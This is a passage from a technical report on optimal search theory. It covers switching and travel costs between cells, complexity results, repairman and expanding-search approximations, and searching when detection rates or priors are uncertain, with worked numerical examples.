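If the goal is the lowest expected time, Nakai argues that improving everything first is probably no longer best, because it wastes time at the start. A searcher who waits to improve a cell until its turn comes saves that time if the target turns up elsewhere first. In the example, no single plan can be the best one for every deadline. The best plan for a deadline of 0.9 minutes spends 0.501 minutes searching cell 2, but the best plan for 1.0 minute spends only 0.495, and a searcher cannot take back time already spent.

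Nakai's improvements each help one cell, but some improvements, such as fetching a better torch, help in every cell. For the two equal cells with detection probability 0.5 and one-minute looks, the search takes 3.5 minutes on average. If the torch raises the detection probability to 0.8, Lidbetter's formula gives an average of 2 minutes, not counting the time to fetch it. If fetching takes one minute, the search takes 3 minutes on average when the searcher fetches the torch at the start, 3.125 when the searcher waits until the first look has failed, and 3.25 after two failures. Fetching the torch at the start is best whenever the trip takes less than 1.5 minutes, and if the trip takes longer, the searcher should do without the torch.

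## What happens when moving between cells costs something?

An index scores each cell using only that cell's history, which is not enough when every move between cells has a switching cost. If the keys are in one of two rooms a few minutes' walk apart, searching the desk in one room is a better choice for an owner already sitting at it than for an owner in the other room, even if the probabilities are the same.

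The swap proof fails because exchanging two neighbouring looks can change the cost of moving into the pair, between the two looks and out of the pair. Clarkson notes that no simple index gives the best plan once travel costs are included.

### Two equal cells and a switching cost of 2

In the earlier example, two equal cells each have prior 0.5, detection probability 0.5 and a cost of 1 per look, and the best plan has an expected cost of 3.5 without switching costs. Here, each move between the cells also costs 2, but the searcher can start in either cell for free.

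Under strict alternation, the chances of reaching each look are 1, 3/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 3.5. The searcher moves before every look except the first, so the chances of making each move add up to 2.5. The plan's expected cost is 3.5 + 2 × 2.5 = 8.5.

The order with the lowest expected cost that the ordinary rule allows is 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, and so on, in which the searcher moves only before even-numbered looks. The probabilities of making those moves are 3/4, 3/8, 3/16 and so on, which add up to 1.5. The expected cost is therefore 3.5 for the looks plus 2 × 1.5 for the moves, or 6.5.

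An obvious repair is to add the switching cost to the denominator of the index for any cell where the searcher is not standing. After one failed look in cell 1, the index is 0.125 for staying and 0.25/3 = 0.083 for moving, so the searcher stays. After two, staying has an index of 0.0625 and the searcher moves. In cell 2, the same comparison keeps the searcher there for four looks, and every later run also has four. The costs are:

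- first run: 1 + 0.75 = 1.75;
- second run: 2 × 0.625 for the move and 0.625 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.1875 for the looks, or 2.6875;
- each later run: a quarter of the run before it.

The total is 1.75 + 2.6875 / (1 - 1/4) = 5.33. Treating the move as a set-up cost and using the look-ahead index gives the same plan.

A run of three looks followed by runs of four does slightly better. The first run costs 1 + 0.75 + 0.625 = 2.375, the second 2.3125 and the third 0.4297, and from then on each pair of runs costs a sixteenth of the pair before. The total is

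2.375 + (2.3125 + 0.4297) / (1 - 1/16) = 5.30.

So the adjusted rule is not optimal. It counts the price of going to the other cell but not the price of coming back.

### The best plan for the two cells

This example can be solved completely. The searcher should never leave the likelier cell, because the next look there has a higher ratio of detection probability to cost than any run of looks in the other cell once the cost of moving there is included. Suppose the searcher should first leave when the current cell has had k more failed looks than the other. Whenever the difference is k again, the remaining problem is the same apart from the names of the cells, so the searcher should leave again. A best plan therefore starts with a run of k looks, then alternates between the cells in runs of 2k, and only k remains to be chosen.

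| Runs | Cost of looks | Cost of moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | 3.50 | 5.00 | 8.50 |
| 1, 2, 2, ... | 3.50 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
| 2, 4, 4, ... | 3.67 | 1.67 | 5.33 |
| 3, 4, 4, ... | 3.90 | 1.40 | 5.30 |
| **3, 6, 6, ...** | 3.93 | 1.29 | **5.21** |
| 4, 8, 8, ... | 4.27 | 1.13 | 5.40 |

Under the best plan, the searcher looks in cell 1 a third time even though the target is then four times as likely to be in cell 2. A searcher with the same posteriors who was standing in cell 2 would look there instead, so no index that ignores the searcher's position can produce both choices.

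For a switching cost s, with r = (1/2)^k, the expected cost of the plan is

k/2 + 2 + k r / (1 - r) + (s/2) (1 + r) / (1 - r).

Comparing values of k gives the best run lengths:

| Switching cost, as a multiple of the cost of a look | Best runs |
|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 1, then 2 each time |
| 0.25 to 1.375 | 2, then 4 each time |
| 1.375 to 4.44 | 3, then 6 each time |
| 4.44 to 11.5 | 4, then 8 each time |

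The runs grow slowly because each failed look halves the chance that another look in the same cell will succeed.

### Where a ratio still works

If every look starts and ends at a base, the searcher can add the round-trip time to c_i and follow the ordinary rule. More generally, the searcher can swap two excursions that start and end at the same place without affecting any other move, so the one with the larger ratio of detection probability to total time should come first.

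The rule also holds if looks never miss and every move costs the same amount s. The searcher never looks twice in a cell, so every look after the first follows a move. Kikuta (2008), in *Search Problem with Two Levels of Examination Costs*, showed that it is then best to search cells in decreasing order of p_i / (s + c_i). With imperfect looks this argument fails, because a second look in the same cell requires no move.

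### Cells in a line

The earliest work on travel costs arranged the cells in a line. Gluss (1961), in *Approximately optimal one‐dimensional search policies in which search costs vary through time*, studied a searcher who starts at one end. Each look has a fixed cost, and the cost of travel is proportional to distance. A look always finds the target if it is in the cell being searched. If all cells are equally likely to hold the target, or nearer cells are more likely to, the searcher should search them in order. The problem is harder when farther cells are more likely, because the searcher must decide which nearer cells to skip and check on the way back. Gluss found approximately optimal plans for priors that rise in proportion to distance. The application was defence, where repeated searches have left fewer enemies near the base.

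Kikuta (1990), in *A One-Dimensional Search with Traveling Cost*, put the searcher in the middle of the line, with the same priors on both sides. The searcher sweeps outwards, first on one side, then on the other, and has to choose when to turn. In one example, each side has ten cells, and the priors fall steadily from 10/110 for the nearest cell to 1/110 for the farthest. The best plan depends on the cost of a look relative to the cost of walking one cell:

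| Cost of a look, in steps | Cells searched before each turn |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | left to 7, right to 10, then the rest of the left |
| 4.89 to 11.33 | left to 4, right to 8, left to 10, then the rest of the right |
| 31 to 59.33 | left to 2, right to 5, left to 7, right to 9, left to 10, then the rest of the right |
| above 322 | left to 1, right to 2, left to 3, and so on |

The last row is the order the ordinary rule gives, with ties broken to save walking. It is the best of these plans only if one look costs more than 322 steps, because changing sides saves very little looking when neighbouring priors are so close.

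Searching the far cells first is sometimes better than sweeping outwards. Suppose there are two cells on each side of the start, with prior probabilities of 1/6 for each near cell and 1/3 for each far one, and each look costs as much as c steps. Searching outwards on one side and then the other has an expected cost of (11 + 8c)/3 steps. Walking to the far cell on each side, searching it, and searching the near one on the way back has an expected cost of (13 + 7c)/3, which is lower whenever a look costs more than two steps.

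### When to finish one group before leaving it

Cells often come in groups that are expensive to move between. Kikuta's 2008 paper gives the example of a lost ship, where some regions need only patrol boats and others need helicopters as well. Suppose cells A and B cost 2.25 to search and have priors 0.4 and 0.2, and cells C and D cost 1 and have priors 0.267 and 0.133. A move costs 1 within a group and 2 between groups, the start is free and looks never miss. Kikuta's formulas give these costs:

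| Order | How the searcher chose it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, D, B | ordinary rule | 5.97 |
| A, B, C, D | one group at a time | 5.67 |
| C, D, A, B | one group at a time | 5.67 |
| C, A, B, D | ratio with the next move added to the cost | 5.60 |
| A, C, D, B | comparison of all orders | 5.57 |

The best plan searches A, the most likely cell, then the low-cost group, C and D, and then goes back for B. The best order would be A, B, C, D if a look at A or B cost less than 2, and C, D, A, B if it cost more than 2.5.

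Kikuta proved that the searcher should finish one group before starting the other if the cells within each group are equally likely, or if the cost of moving between groups is high enough. Roughly, the ordinary rule then applies to whole groups, so the searcher should start with the group that has the higher total probability per unit of total cost, including moves.

Alpern and Lidbetter (2020), in *Search and Delivery Man Problems*, asked the same question about passages that branch like a tree, such as a cave where a child is lost. They define the density of a region as its probability divided by its length. If the density of what lies beyond a point never falls as the searcher goes deeper, it is best to finish each branch before leaving it. A target spread evenly along the passages meets this condition. If the target is equally likely to be at any junction or dead end, and the searcher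 can choose where to start, the best starting point is the dead end with the largest total distance to all the others. A searcher who starts there never has to walk back to it.

### Why there is no fast general method

Lössner and Wegener, in *Discrete Sequential Search with Positive Switch Cost*, allowed imperfect looks and a different cost for every move. For problems in which some best plan eventually repeats, they bounded the lengths of the opening phase and the repeating block. Only finitely many plans fall within these bounds, so the searcher can find a best one by comparing them all. The best plan for the two equal cells opens with three looks and then repeats a block of twelve.

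The number of plans to compare can be enormous. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Wegener (1985), in *Optimal search with positive switch cost is NP-hard*, showed why a fast method for finding an optimal search is unlikely to exist when moving between cells has a cost. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Wegener's proof builds on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and it holds even if all cells have the same detection probability and the same cost per look.

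Trummel and Weisinger (1986), in *The Complexity of the Optimal Searcher Path Problem*, proved that finding the path with the shortest mean time to detection is also NP-hard. They also proved that the problem of finding the target by a deadline is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. For example, suppose n cells are equally likely to hold the target, looks take no time and never miss, and the searcher can move only between neighbouring cells, at one minute per move. The searcher can be certain of finding the target within n - 1 minutes only if some path visits every cell exactly once, and deciding whether such a path exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

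NP-hardness concerns how the work grows in the worst case as cells are added. A problem with ten cells can still be easy, and fast methods may still exist for special layouts or for finding nearly optimal plans. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for the Expanding Search Problem* (Griesbach, Hommelsheim and colleagues, 2023) lists several results for equally likely cells and perfect looks. If the cells lie on a line, an exact method takes time proportional to their number. A fast exact method also exists for trees whose connections all have the same length, but the problem is NP-hard for trees whose connections have length 0 or 1.

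### The travelling repairman

With perfect detection, search with travel costs is the travelling repairman problem, in which a repairman visits customers in different places and tries to minimise their total waiting time. The prior of a cell corresponds to the number of customers in one place. An early detour delays every customer who is still waiting, so it adds more to the total than a late detour of the same length. In the travelling salesman problem, the two detours are equally bad because only the length of the whole route matters.

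Computer scientists measure a fast method by its approximation factor, the largest possible ratio between the cost of its plan and the lowest possible cost. For equally likely cells and any distances for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the first such method had a factor of 144, and the best now has 3.59. For points in the plane, Sitters found an approximation scheme, a family of methods that can bring the factor as close to 1 as desired but need more computation to get closer. *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for the weighted Euclidean Minimum Latency Problem* (Skachkov and Dorn, 2026) gives a scheme for any fixed number of dimensions and any priors. It splits the route into phases that start and end at the starting point, and cuts each phase into a constant number of blocks. It treats every cell in a block as if it were visited at the end of the block, which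 makes the cost a simple sum of block lengths. *A Constant-Factor Approximation for Directed Latency* (2025) deals with moves that cost more in one direction than in the other, such as walking uphill.

Imperfect looks fit the same model. Each possible look at a cell becomes a customer at the end of a dead-end street off that cell. The street's length is half the cost of a look, so driving in and out takes as long as the look. The customer for the look after m failures has weight p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i, the chance that this look finds the target. The streets off one cell are equally long, so the repairman can always serve the heaviest remaining customer there first, which puts the looks in their natural order. The factor of 3.59 therefore carries over to imperfect looks, apart from a small loss from rounding the probabilities and cutting off the infinite list of looks.

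This guarantee is weak for a small problem. For the two equal cells, a plan could cost up to 18.7 and still meet the factor of 3.59, but even strict alternation costs only 8.5.

### When ground already covered is free to cross

In some searches, a route takes substantial time or effort only on the first crossing. A rescue team that has cleared rubble from a road can then drive along it quickly, and a miner who has dug a tunnel can walk back through it. In expanding search, the searcher adds one connection at a time to the territory already reached, and only new connections count toward the total time or effort. On a tree, each connection is a task with at most one immediate prerequisite, as with the panel that hides two cells. Alpern and Lidbetter found a fast exact method for this case.

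The 2023 paper by Griesbach and colleagues lowered the best known factor for general networks from 8 to 2e, about 5.44, where e is about 2.718. For every number k, their method builds a network that connects k cells to the start and is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. No plan can reach k cells in less time than building the shortest such network takes. The searcher builds a series of these networks, each roughly γ times as long as the one before. The lengths of the earlier networks form a geometric series, so the delay is at most 2γ²/(γ - 1) times the lowest possible, which is 8 when γ is 2. Averaging over different lengths for the first network and taking γ = e lowers the factor to 2e.

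If the cells are not equally likely, the factor is 2e plus an arbitrarily small amount. Griesbach and colleagues found an approximation scheme for points in space with straight-line distances. They also proved that no such scheme exists for general networks unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

Griesbach, Hommelsheim and Klimm (2026), in *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives*, study searches where the first crossing of a connection incurs its full cost and each later crossing incurs a fraction α of it. Expanding search is the case α = 0, and the repairman problem is the case α = 1. For equally likely cells, their approximation factor falls smoothly from 5.44 at α = 0 to 3.59 at α = 1, and is about 4.24 at α = 1/2. They also proved that for every α there is some factor above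 1 that no fast method can guarantee unless P = NP.

### Imperfect looks within a time budget

Chakraborty and colleagues studied a robot that flies between rooftops with an imperfect sensor and has a fixed amount of time. The goal is to maximize the chance of detection, which doesn't depend on the order of the looks. If a plan visits a rooftop twice, the robot can make all its looks there on the first visit and skip the second, which never lengthens the route. So at least one optimal plan visits each chosen rooftop only once, along the shortest path through them.

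With two equal cells and a budget of 9, a searcher who looks four times in one cell, moves once and looks three times in the other finds the target with probability 0.906. The order 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 gives a probability of 0.813 on the same budget, and strict alternation gives 0.625. The theorem doesn't hold when the aim is to minimize expected cost, because a searcher who never returned to a cell might never find the target.

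Choosing the places is still NP-hard, even if they are all equally likely and equally easy to search. For that case, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a fast method can match the best possible chance of detection if it may exceed the time budget by any chosen small percentage. The method divides the looks as evenly as possible among the chosen places. If the order of the places is fixed, dynamic programming finds the best places to search and the best number of looks for each, and the only error comes from rounding travel times.

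They compared three methods on 890 test problems, with a limit of five minutes for each. An exact solver found a best plan in 556 of them. Dynamic programming along an approximately shortest route consistently came within 5% of the best bound in a fraction of the solver's time. A greedy method, which always chose the place with the highest ratio of probability to the cost of moving there and searching it, was the fastest but far from the best bound. That result may understate how well the ratio rule performs, because the published pseudocode multiplies the probability of a place by its overlook probability instead of its detection probability, which favours places where a search is more likely to miss the target.

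### Planning a search with moves

When moving between cells has a high cost, the searcher should stay in a cell longer than the ordinary rule suggests. This also holds in some related problems. Vaidhiyan and Sundaresan (2015), in *Active Search with a Cost for Switching Actions*, studied an experimenter who chooses tests one at a time to decide between hypotheses. They proved that a "sluggish" version of a standard procedure is asymptotically optimal as the cost of each test becomes small, even if switching tests has an extra cost.

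The searcher can group cells that are close together and choose between groups by total probability per unit of total cost, including the cost of moving. The searcher can then check whether leaving an unlikely or expensive cell for later lowers the cost, as it did for cell B.

A computer can solve small problems exactly. If looks never miss, the best continuation depends only on which cells the searcher has searched and where the searcher is. With 12 cells there are fewer than 50,000 such situations, compared with 479 million possible search orders. If looks can miss, the program must also count the failed looks in each cell. With four cells and up to 15 failed looks in each, there are about 262,000 situations. At a detection probability of 0.5, fifteen looks in the right cell all miss only about three times in 100,000, so stopping the calculation there makes almost no difference.

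For larger problems, the ordinary rule is still useful as a check, because the cost of its plan with all moves free is a lower limit on the cost of any plan with moves included. If a plan with sensible runs and groups comes within a few percent of that limit, no other plan can cost much less.

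## What if the detection rates are unknown?

This report has so far assumed that the searcher knows the detection probability of every cell, but most real searchers have only an estimate. The owner of the keys may believe that a look in the rucksack would find them half the time if they were there, when the true probability is 0.2. If the searcher learns only that each look has failed, a small change to the index is enough to handle this uncertainty. If the searcher can also learn the rate in some other way, a look or a test may be worth making for the information alone, and the rule does not account for that value.

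### A fixed rate and no news except failure

Suppose the detection probability of a cell is a fixed number Q that the searcher doesn't know, and write E[...] for an average over the values that the searcher thinks Q may have. For any particular Q, the chance, judged before the search starts, that the look after m failures at cell i finds the target is p_i Q (1 - Q)^m. Averaging over Q and dividing by the cost gives a new index:

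p_i E[Q (1 - Q)^m] / c_i.

Kelly proved in 1982, as Clarkson reports, that this index gives the best plan when all looks take the same time and the searcher has the same beliefs about the rate in every cell. The result extends to unequal costs and beliefs, because the new index never rises. From one look to the next, the average changes by

E[Q (1 - Q)^m] - E[Q (1 - Q)^(m+1)] = E[Q² (1 - Q)^m],

which cannot be negative. Stone's condition for looks that are not all alike therefore holds. The averages also shrink towards zero, so sorting the looks by index gives a proper list.

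The new index still measures the chance of success on the next look per unit of cost. After m failed looks at cell i, the posterior of the cell is p_i E[(1 - Q)^m] / D, where D is again the chance that all the looks so far fail. If the target is there and m looks have missed it, the expected detection rate is

E[Q (1 - Q)^m] / E[(1 - Q)^m].

Multiplying the two gives p_i E[Q (1 - Q)^m] / D, so the two forms of the rule again pick the same cell.

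The formula is the same even if the rates in different cells are linked, for example because they all depend on the same torch. If the target is in the desk, a look in the rucksack fails however good the torch is, so the failure is no evidence about the torch.

The expected detection rate for a cell must be calculated assuming the target is there. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in either of two cells, which share one unknown rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A look costs 1 in cell 1 and 2.5 in cell 2. After one failed look in cell 1, the probability that the target is there falls to 1/3. The expected rate is 1/3 if the target is in cell 1 and still 1/2 if it is in cell 2. The ratios of detection probability to cost are (1/3 × 1/3) / 1 = 0.111 for cell 1 and (2/3 × 1/2) / 2.5 = 0.133 for cell 2, so the searcher should look in cell 2 next. A searcher who uses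 the overall average rate of 4/9 for both cells gets 0.148 and 0.119, and wrongly looks in cell 1 again.

If the detection rate changes independently at random from look to look and the searcher never learns it, the chance of m misses in a row is (1 - E[Q])^m, where E[Q] is the average rate. The searcher can therefore use this average in the original index and still search optimally. Using the average causes errors only when one unknown rate applies to many looks.

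### What a single estimate gets wrong

Suppose every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so that the average is 0.5. Then E[Q (1 - Q)^m] is 1 / ((m + 1)(m + 2)). The table compares this with a known rate of 0.5, for a target that is in the cell:

| Failed looks, m | Success on the next look, rate known to be 0.5 | Success on the next look, rate uniform | Chance that all m looks miss, rate uniform | Expected rate after m misses |
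|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/20 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 1/30 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 1/10 | 1/11 |

A searcher who treats the rate as exactly 0.5 makes two mistakes that partly cancel. After a few failures, the searcher overestimates the chance that the next look would find the target if it is there, because failures are evidence that the rate is low. The searcher also underestimates the chance that the target is still there, because failed looks at a low rate are only weak evidence that it is elsewhere. The overestimate matters more for the second, third and fourth looks, and the underestimate matters more from the fifth look onward.

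The same happens with other beliefs about the rate. For the second look,

E[Q (1 - Q)] = E[Q] (1 - E[Q]) - Var(Q),

so using the average overstates the chance of success by exactly the variance of Q. After many looks, only low values of Q remain plausible, and E[Q (1 - Q)^m] shrinks more slowly than the estimate based on the average.

For example, suppose a search covers two equally likely cells and each look costs 1. Cell A's detection rate is unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and cell B's is known to be 0.2. One searcher uses the new index, and another uses the old index with A's rate set to its prior mean of 0.5.

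| Looks made | Looks at A, new index | Looks at A, estimate of 0.5 | Target still unfound, new index | Target still unfound, estimate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 27 | 13 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 69 | 26 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

The searcher with the estimate begins with two looks at A, when one is enough, and later returns to A too rarely. The early mistake does little harm, but after 100 looks this searcher is more than twice as likely to still be searching.

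Uncertainty about the rate can also change the long-run division of looks. In the earlier example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and a known rate of 0.5 in both cells, the searcher looks four times at cell 1 and then alternates. If the rates are instead uniformly distributed, the k-th look at cell 1 has index 0.9 / (k (k + 1)) and the j-th look at cell 2 has index 0.1 / (j (j + 1)), so exactly 3j looks at cell 1 come before the j-th look at cell 2. The plan therefore repeats 1, 1, 1, 2 forever, and three quarters of the looks go to cell 1. In general, with uniformly distributed rates, each cell's long-run share of the looks is proportional to the square root of its prior. Clarkson says that Kelly also found long-run patterns that depend on the priors, whereas Matula's condition for a repeating plan does not involve them.

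In the uniform case, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so minimizing expected cost cannot rank the plans. The k-th look at the right cell has an expected rate of 1/(k + 1), the same falling rate that made the expected number of looks infinite in the earlier example. When looks cost the same, the new index is still a sound guide, because it gives the best chance of success within any number of looks. A plan can have a finite expected cost only if E[1/Q] is finite in every cell. The expected cost can be made finite if rates near zero are rare enough. For example, if the density of Q is 6Q(1 - Q), the average rate is still 0.5, and a searcher who knows which cell holds the target needs 3 looks on average, compared with 2 when the rate is known to be 0.5.

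This problem has a continuous version in searches at sea. *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* deals with a sensor whose sweep width, roughly the width of the strip it covers, is fixed but unknown. The searcher's beliefs about the width follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers. With a known width w, effort z at the right spot misses the target with probability e^(-wz). If w has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 1, the average miss probability is 1 / (1 + z), which matches the discrete result for a uniform rate. The paper gives formulas for the best plans and, when the target's location has a normal prior, compares their expected search times with those of plans that assume a known width.

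### A chance that looking is useless

The beliefs above gave no weight to a rate of exactly zero. Suppose instead that with probability z the looks at a cell cannot find the target at all, as when the keys have slipped into the lining, and that otherwise the rate is q. The index becomes

p_i (1 - z) q (1 - q)^m / c_i.

However often the searcher looks in cell i, there remains a probability p_i z that the target is there and cannot be found. Suppose there are two equally likely cells, z is 1% in each, and q is otherwise 0.5. The probability that ten looks in each cell all fail is then 0.01 + 0.99/1024 = 0.011. If they do all fail, the chance that further looking is useless has risen from 1% to 91%.

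This is the same problem as a search with an unsearchable cell, which *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* treats. The searcher replaces each prior p_i by p_i (1 - z_i) and gives the unsearchable cell the sum of the p_i z_i. Suppose the keys are equally likely to be in the rucksack or the desk, and there is a one in five chance that they have slipped out of reach, wherever they are. The rucksack and the desk then each have a prior of 0.4, and the unsearchable cell has 0.2. These are the same numbers as in the earlier street example, so an owner who values the keys at 20 minutes should again give up after seven looks.

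A searcher who has never considered that the detection rate could be zero would search forever. Estimating the average rate does not prevent this, because the average can be 0.5 whether or not zero is possible.

### Learning the rate during the search

If the searcher learns only that each look has failed, the plan can be a fixed list, and no look has extra value as a source of information. This changes if the searcher can learn about the rate in another way, such as by seeing how bright the light was during a look, or by finding other objects of the same kind and so learning how well the method works.

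In 1976, Hall studied a case in which the detection rate of each look is random and the searcher learns it right after the look. To get a location's index, the searcher multiplies its prior probability by the chance that every past look there would have missed, given the rates that occurred, and then by the average rate of the next look. Hall's rule is to pick the location with the largest index per unit of cost. According to Clarkson, this rule is best when the rates of different looks are independent and no index can rise.

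Learning the rates of past looks helps here, even though they don't predict future rates. Suppose two cells are equally likely to contain the object, and each look independently has a detection rate of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. The searcher looks once in each cell and has one look left. If the searcher doesn't know the first two rates, the third look succeeds with probability 0.125. Knowing them raises this to 0.175, because the searcher can return to a cell where the rate was 0.1, if there is one.

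*Strongly Optimal Policies in Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities* (Hall, 1977) allows the rates to depend on one another. If the overlook probabilities satisfy a monotonicity condition, the myopic rule still gives a searcher with a fixed number of looks the best chance of success.

Some condition of this kind is necessary, because learning that a cell's looks are good can raise its index. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in A or B, and the searcher has two looks. B has a known rate of 0.12. A has a rate of 0.5 with probability 0.2 and a rate of zero otherwise, and the first look there reveals which. The myopic rule compares 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A with 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for B. It chooses B twice, for a total chance of 0.113. Starting with A is better:

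- the look at A finds the target with probability 0.05;
- if A turns out to have the good rate, a second look there succeeds with probability 0.125, which adds 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025;
- if A is useless, the searcher turns to B, which adds 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048.

The total is 0.123. The searcher should look first in the cell with the worse ratio, because looking there may reveal a much better ratio.

An index can still solve problems like this one if looks at a cell reveal only that cell's rate. In Kelly's slot-machine argument, an arm's state can include everything the searcher has learned about the cell, and it still changes only when the searcher looks there. The look-ahead index must then allow for stopping early. Looking at A once, and again only if the rate is good, succeeds with probability 0.075 and takes 1.2 looks on average, a ratio of 0.0625, which is higher than the 0.06 for B.

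If the unknown rate is a property of the detector instead, what the searcher learns in one cell changes the prospects in all the others. The arms are no longer independent, so the theorem of Gittins and Jones doesn't apply, and the searcher may have to compare whole search plans.

Liebig (1996), in *Discounted Bayesian search problems with unknown detection probabilities*, treats the detection rates, the number of targets and where they tend to be as uncertain. The goal is to find either one target or all of them at the lowest expected cost, with later costs counting for less. Liebig gives sufficient conditions for a greedy policy to be best and, for some examples where it isn't, an upper bound on the loss from using it.

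### When is a test worth its cost?

A searcher can also measure the detection rate directly by hiding a similar object in a known place and searching for it. This test takes time and cannot find the real target, so a searcher who follows the rule never runs it, just as they never move the wardrobe.

For example, suppose the target is equally likely to be in X or Y. A look at X takes 10 minutes, and its detection rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. A look at Y takes 30 minutes and always finds the target if it is there. Without a test, the best plan is to look once at X, then at Y, and then at X until the target turns up. This takes 55.3 minutes on average.

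| What the searcher knows about X | Best first look | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| rate is 0.9 | X | 27.1 |
| rate is 0.1 | Y | 80.0 |
| nothing beyond the equal chances | X | 55.3 |
| a test found the planted target | X | 32.7 |
| a test missed the planted target | Y | 75.6 |

Knowing the rate exactly would bring the average down to 53.5 minutes, so no amount of testing can save more than about 1.8 minutes. One test, which finds the planted target half the time, brings the average down to 54.1 minutes. This saves 1.15 minutes, so the test is worth running only if it takes less time than that. If the first test finds the target, a second saves nothing, because the searcher would start with X whatever its result. If the first test misses, a second saves an average of 0.45 minutes.

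These savings are small even though the two possible rates are far apart. The rate has a large effect on how long the search takes, but most of that effect is the same whichever plan the searcher follows. A test is useful only if its result could change the plan. If a look at Y takes 120 minutes instead of 30, the best plan starts with X, X, Y whether the rate is 0.9 or 0.1, so the test isn't worth doing, however little time it takes.

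Tests are more valuable when one result guides many decisions, as when the same method will be used in hundreds of cells, or when the searcher must decide whether to give up. In *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, Tatsuno and Kisi (1982) studied a searcher who doesn't know how good the sensor is or whether the object is in the area. They used planted targets, called dummies, to improve the estimate of the sensor's ability, and looked for rules on when to stop.

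When the detection rates are unknown, a failed search is hard to interpret, because the object may be absent or the sensor may be poor. Suppose the object is present with probability 0.5 and the sensor's detection rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. After three failed looks, the object is absent with probability 0.73. If the searcher also placed a dummy in the search area and detected it on every look, the probability of absence is 0.998. If the searcher missed the dummy on all three looks, it is only 0.58, and the searcher has learned more about the sensor than about the object.

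This assumes that the planted target is as hard to find as the real one. A searcher who tests a method on keys placed on top of the papers in a desk learns little about the chance of finding keys that have slid underneath. An auditor who plants a known objective in a network to measure how often a method finds it faces the same problem.

### When the prior is wrong

Uncertainty about the prior is easier to handle than uncertainty about the detection rate. Assaf and Zamir proved that, for a single target, the average prior is enough, because the chance of success, p_i q_i (1 - q_i)^m, is proportional to p_i. The average detection rate is not enough, because q_i appears more than once in that expression. The searcher can treat the prior and the rate separately only if beliefs about them are independent. If a cell that is likely to hold the target is also likely to be hard to search, the correct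 numerator for the ratio of detection probability to cost is the average of the whole product.

Suppose one friend thinks that the keys are in the rucksack with probability 0.9, another says 0.3, and the owner trusts them equally. The owner should use the average, 0.6. If a look in the rucksack with detection rate 0.5 then fails, the weight on the first friend's opinion falls from 0.5 to 0.39. The owner doesn't need to track the weights, because updating the average prior gives the same posterior for the rucksack, 0.43, as updating each friend's estimate and averaging the results with the new weights.

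Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, distinguishes the subjective detection probability, which depends on the prior, from the true detection probability, given the target's actual location. The true probability depends only on how much effort the searcher has spent in the cell that contains the target. Hong proved that, under mild conditions, for any prior there is another whose best plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment. If another cell has a higher prior than the target's cell, and the two are equally easy to search, swapping their priors gives this improvement.

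Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, gives an example with two cells and effort that the searcher can divide freely. Effort y in the right cell misses with probability e^(-y), and cell 1 has prior 2/3. The alternative plan in the example is the one that would be best if the prior of cell 1 were 4/5. After 4 units of effort, the two plans have these chances of having missed the target:

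| Plan | Target in cell 1 | Target in cell 2 | Average, with prior 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best for a prior of 2/3 | 9.6% | 19.1% | 12.8% |
| best for a prior of 4/5 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 13.5% |

The alternative is better throughout if the target is in cell 1, but much worse if it is in cell 2. A searcher would have to know the target is in cell 1 to prefer it. Hong concludes that no one can solve the problem of maximising the true probability at every moment, because the only plan that does so spends all its effort in the cell that contains the target. Hong doesn't regard this as a defect of the standard method.

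The same reasoning applies to conflicting priors. The searcher can average the priors and make one plan, or make a plan for each prior and average the plans. Hong shows that averaging the plans can give the higher true detection probability. In the paper's example, two analysts put the probability of cell 1 at 0.99 and 0.17, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the average is 0.785 (the paper gives 0.75). If effort y in the target's cell misses it with probability e^(-y), and the searcher has 8 units of effort, averaging the plans misses a target in cell 1 0.4% of the time, and averaging the priors misses it 1.0% of the time. For a target in cell 2, the figures are 8.4% and 3.5%. If the weights are right, averaging the priors is better overall, with 1.5% of targets missed against 2.1%.

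A long search makes up for a poor prior if the prior gives the right cell some probability. Hong proved that the true detection probability of the best plan then approaches 1 as the search gets longer, provided that enough effort in the right cell is certain to find the target. If the prior gives the right cell zero probability, the searcher never looks there, and the true detection probability stays at zero. Hong cites the search for Flight 370, whose initial model left out the true location because of wrong information.

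How long the recovery takes depends on how well the searcher knows the detection rate. Suppose the target is in cell 2, but the prior strongly favours cell 1, and looks cost the same. The table shows how many times the searcher looks in cell 1 before the first look in cell 2:

| Prior odds in favour of cell 1 | Rate known to be 0.5 | Rate uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 4 | 3 |
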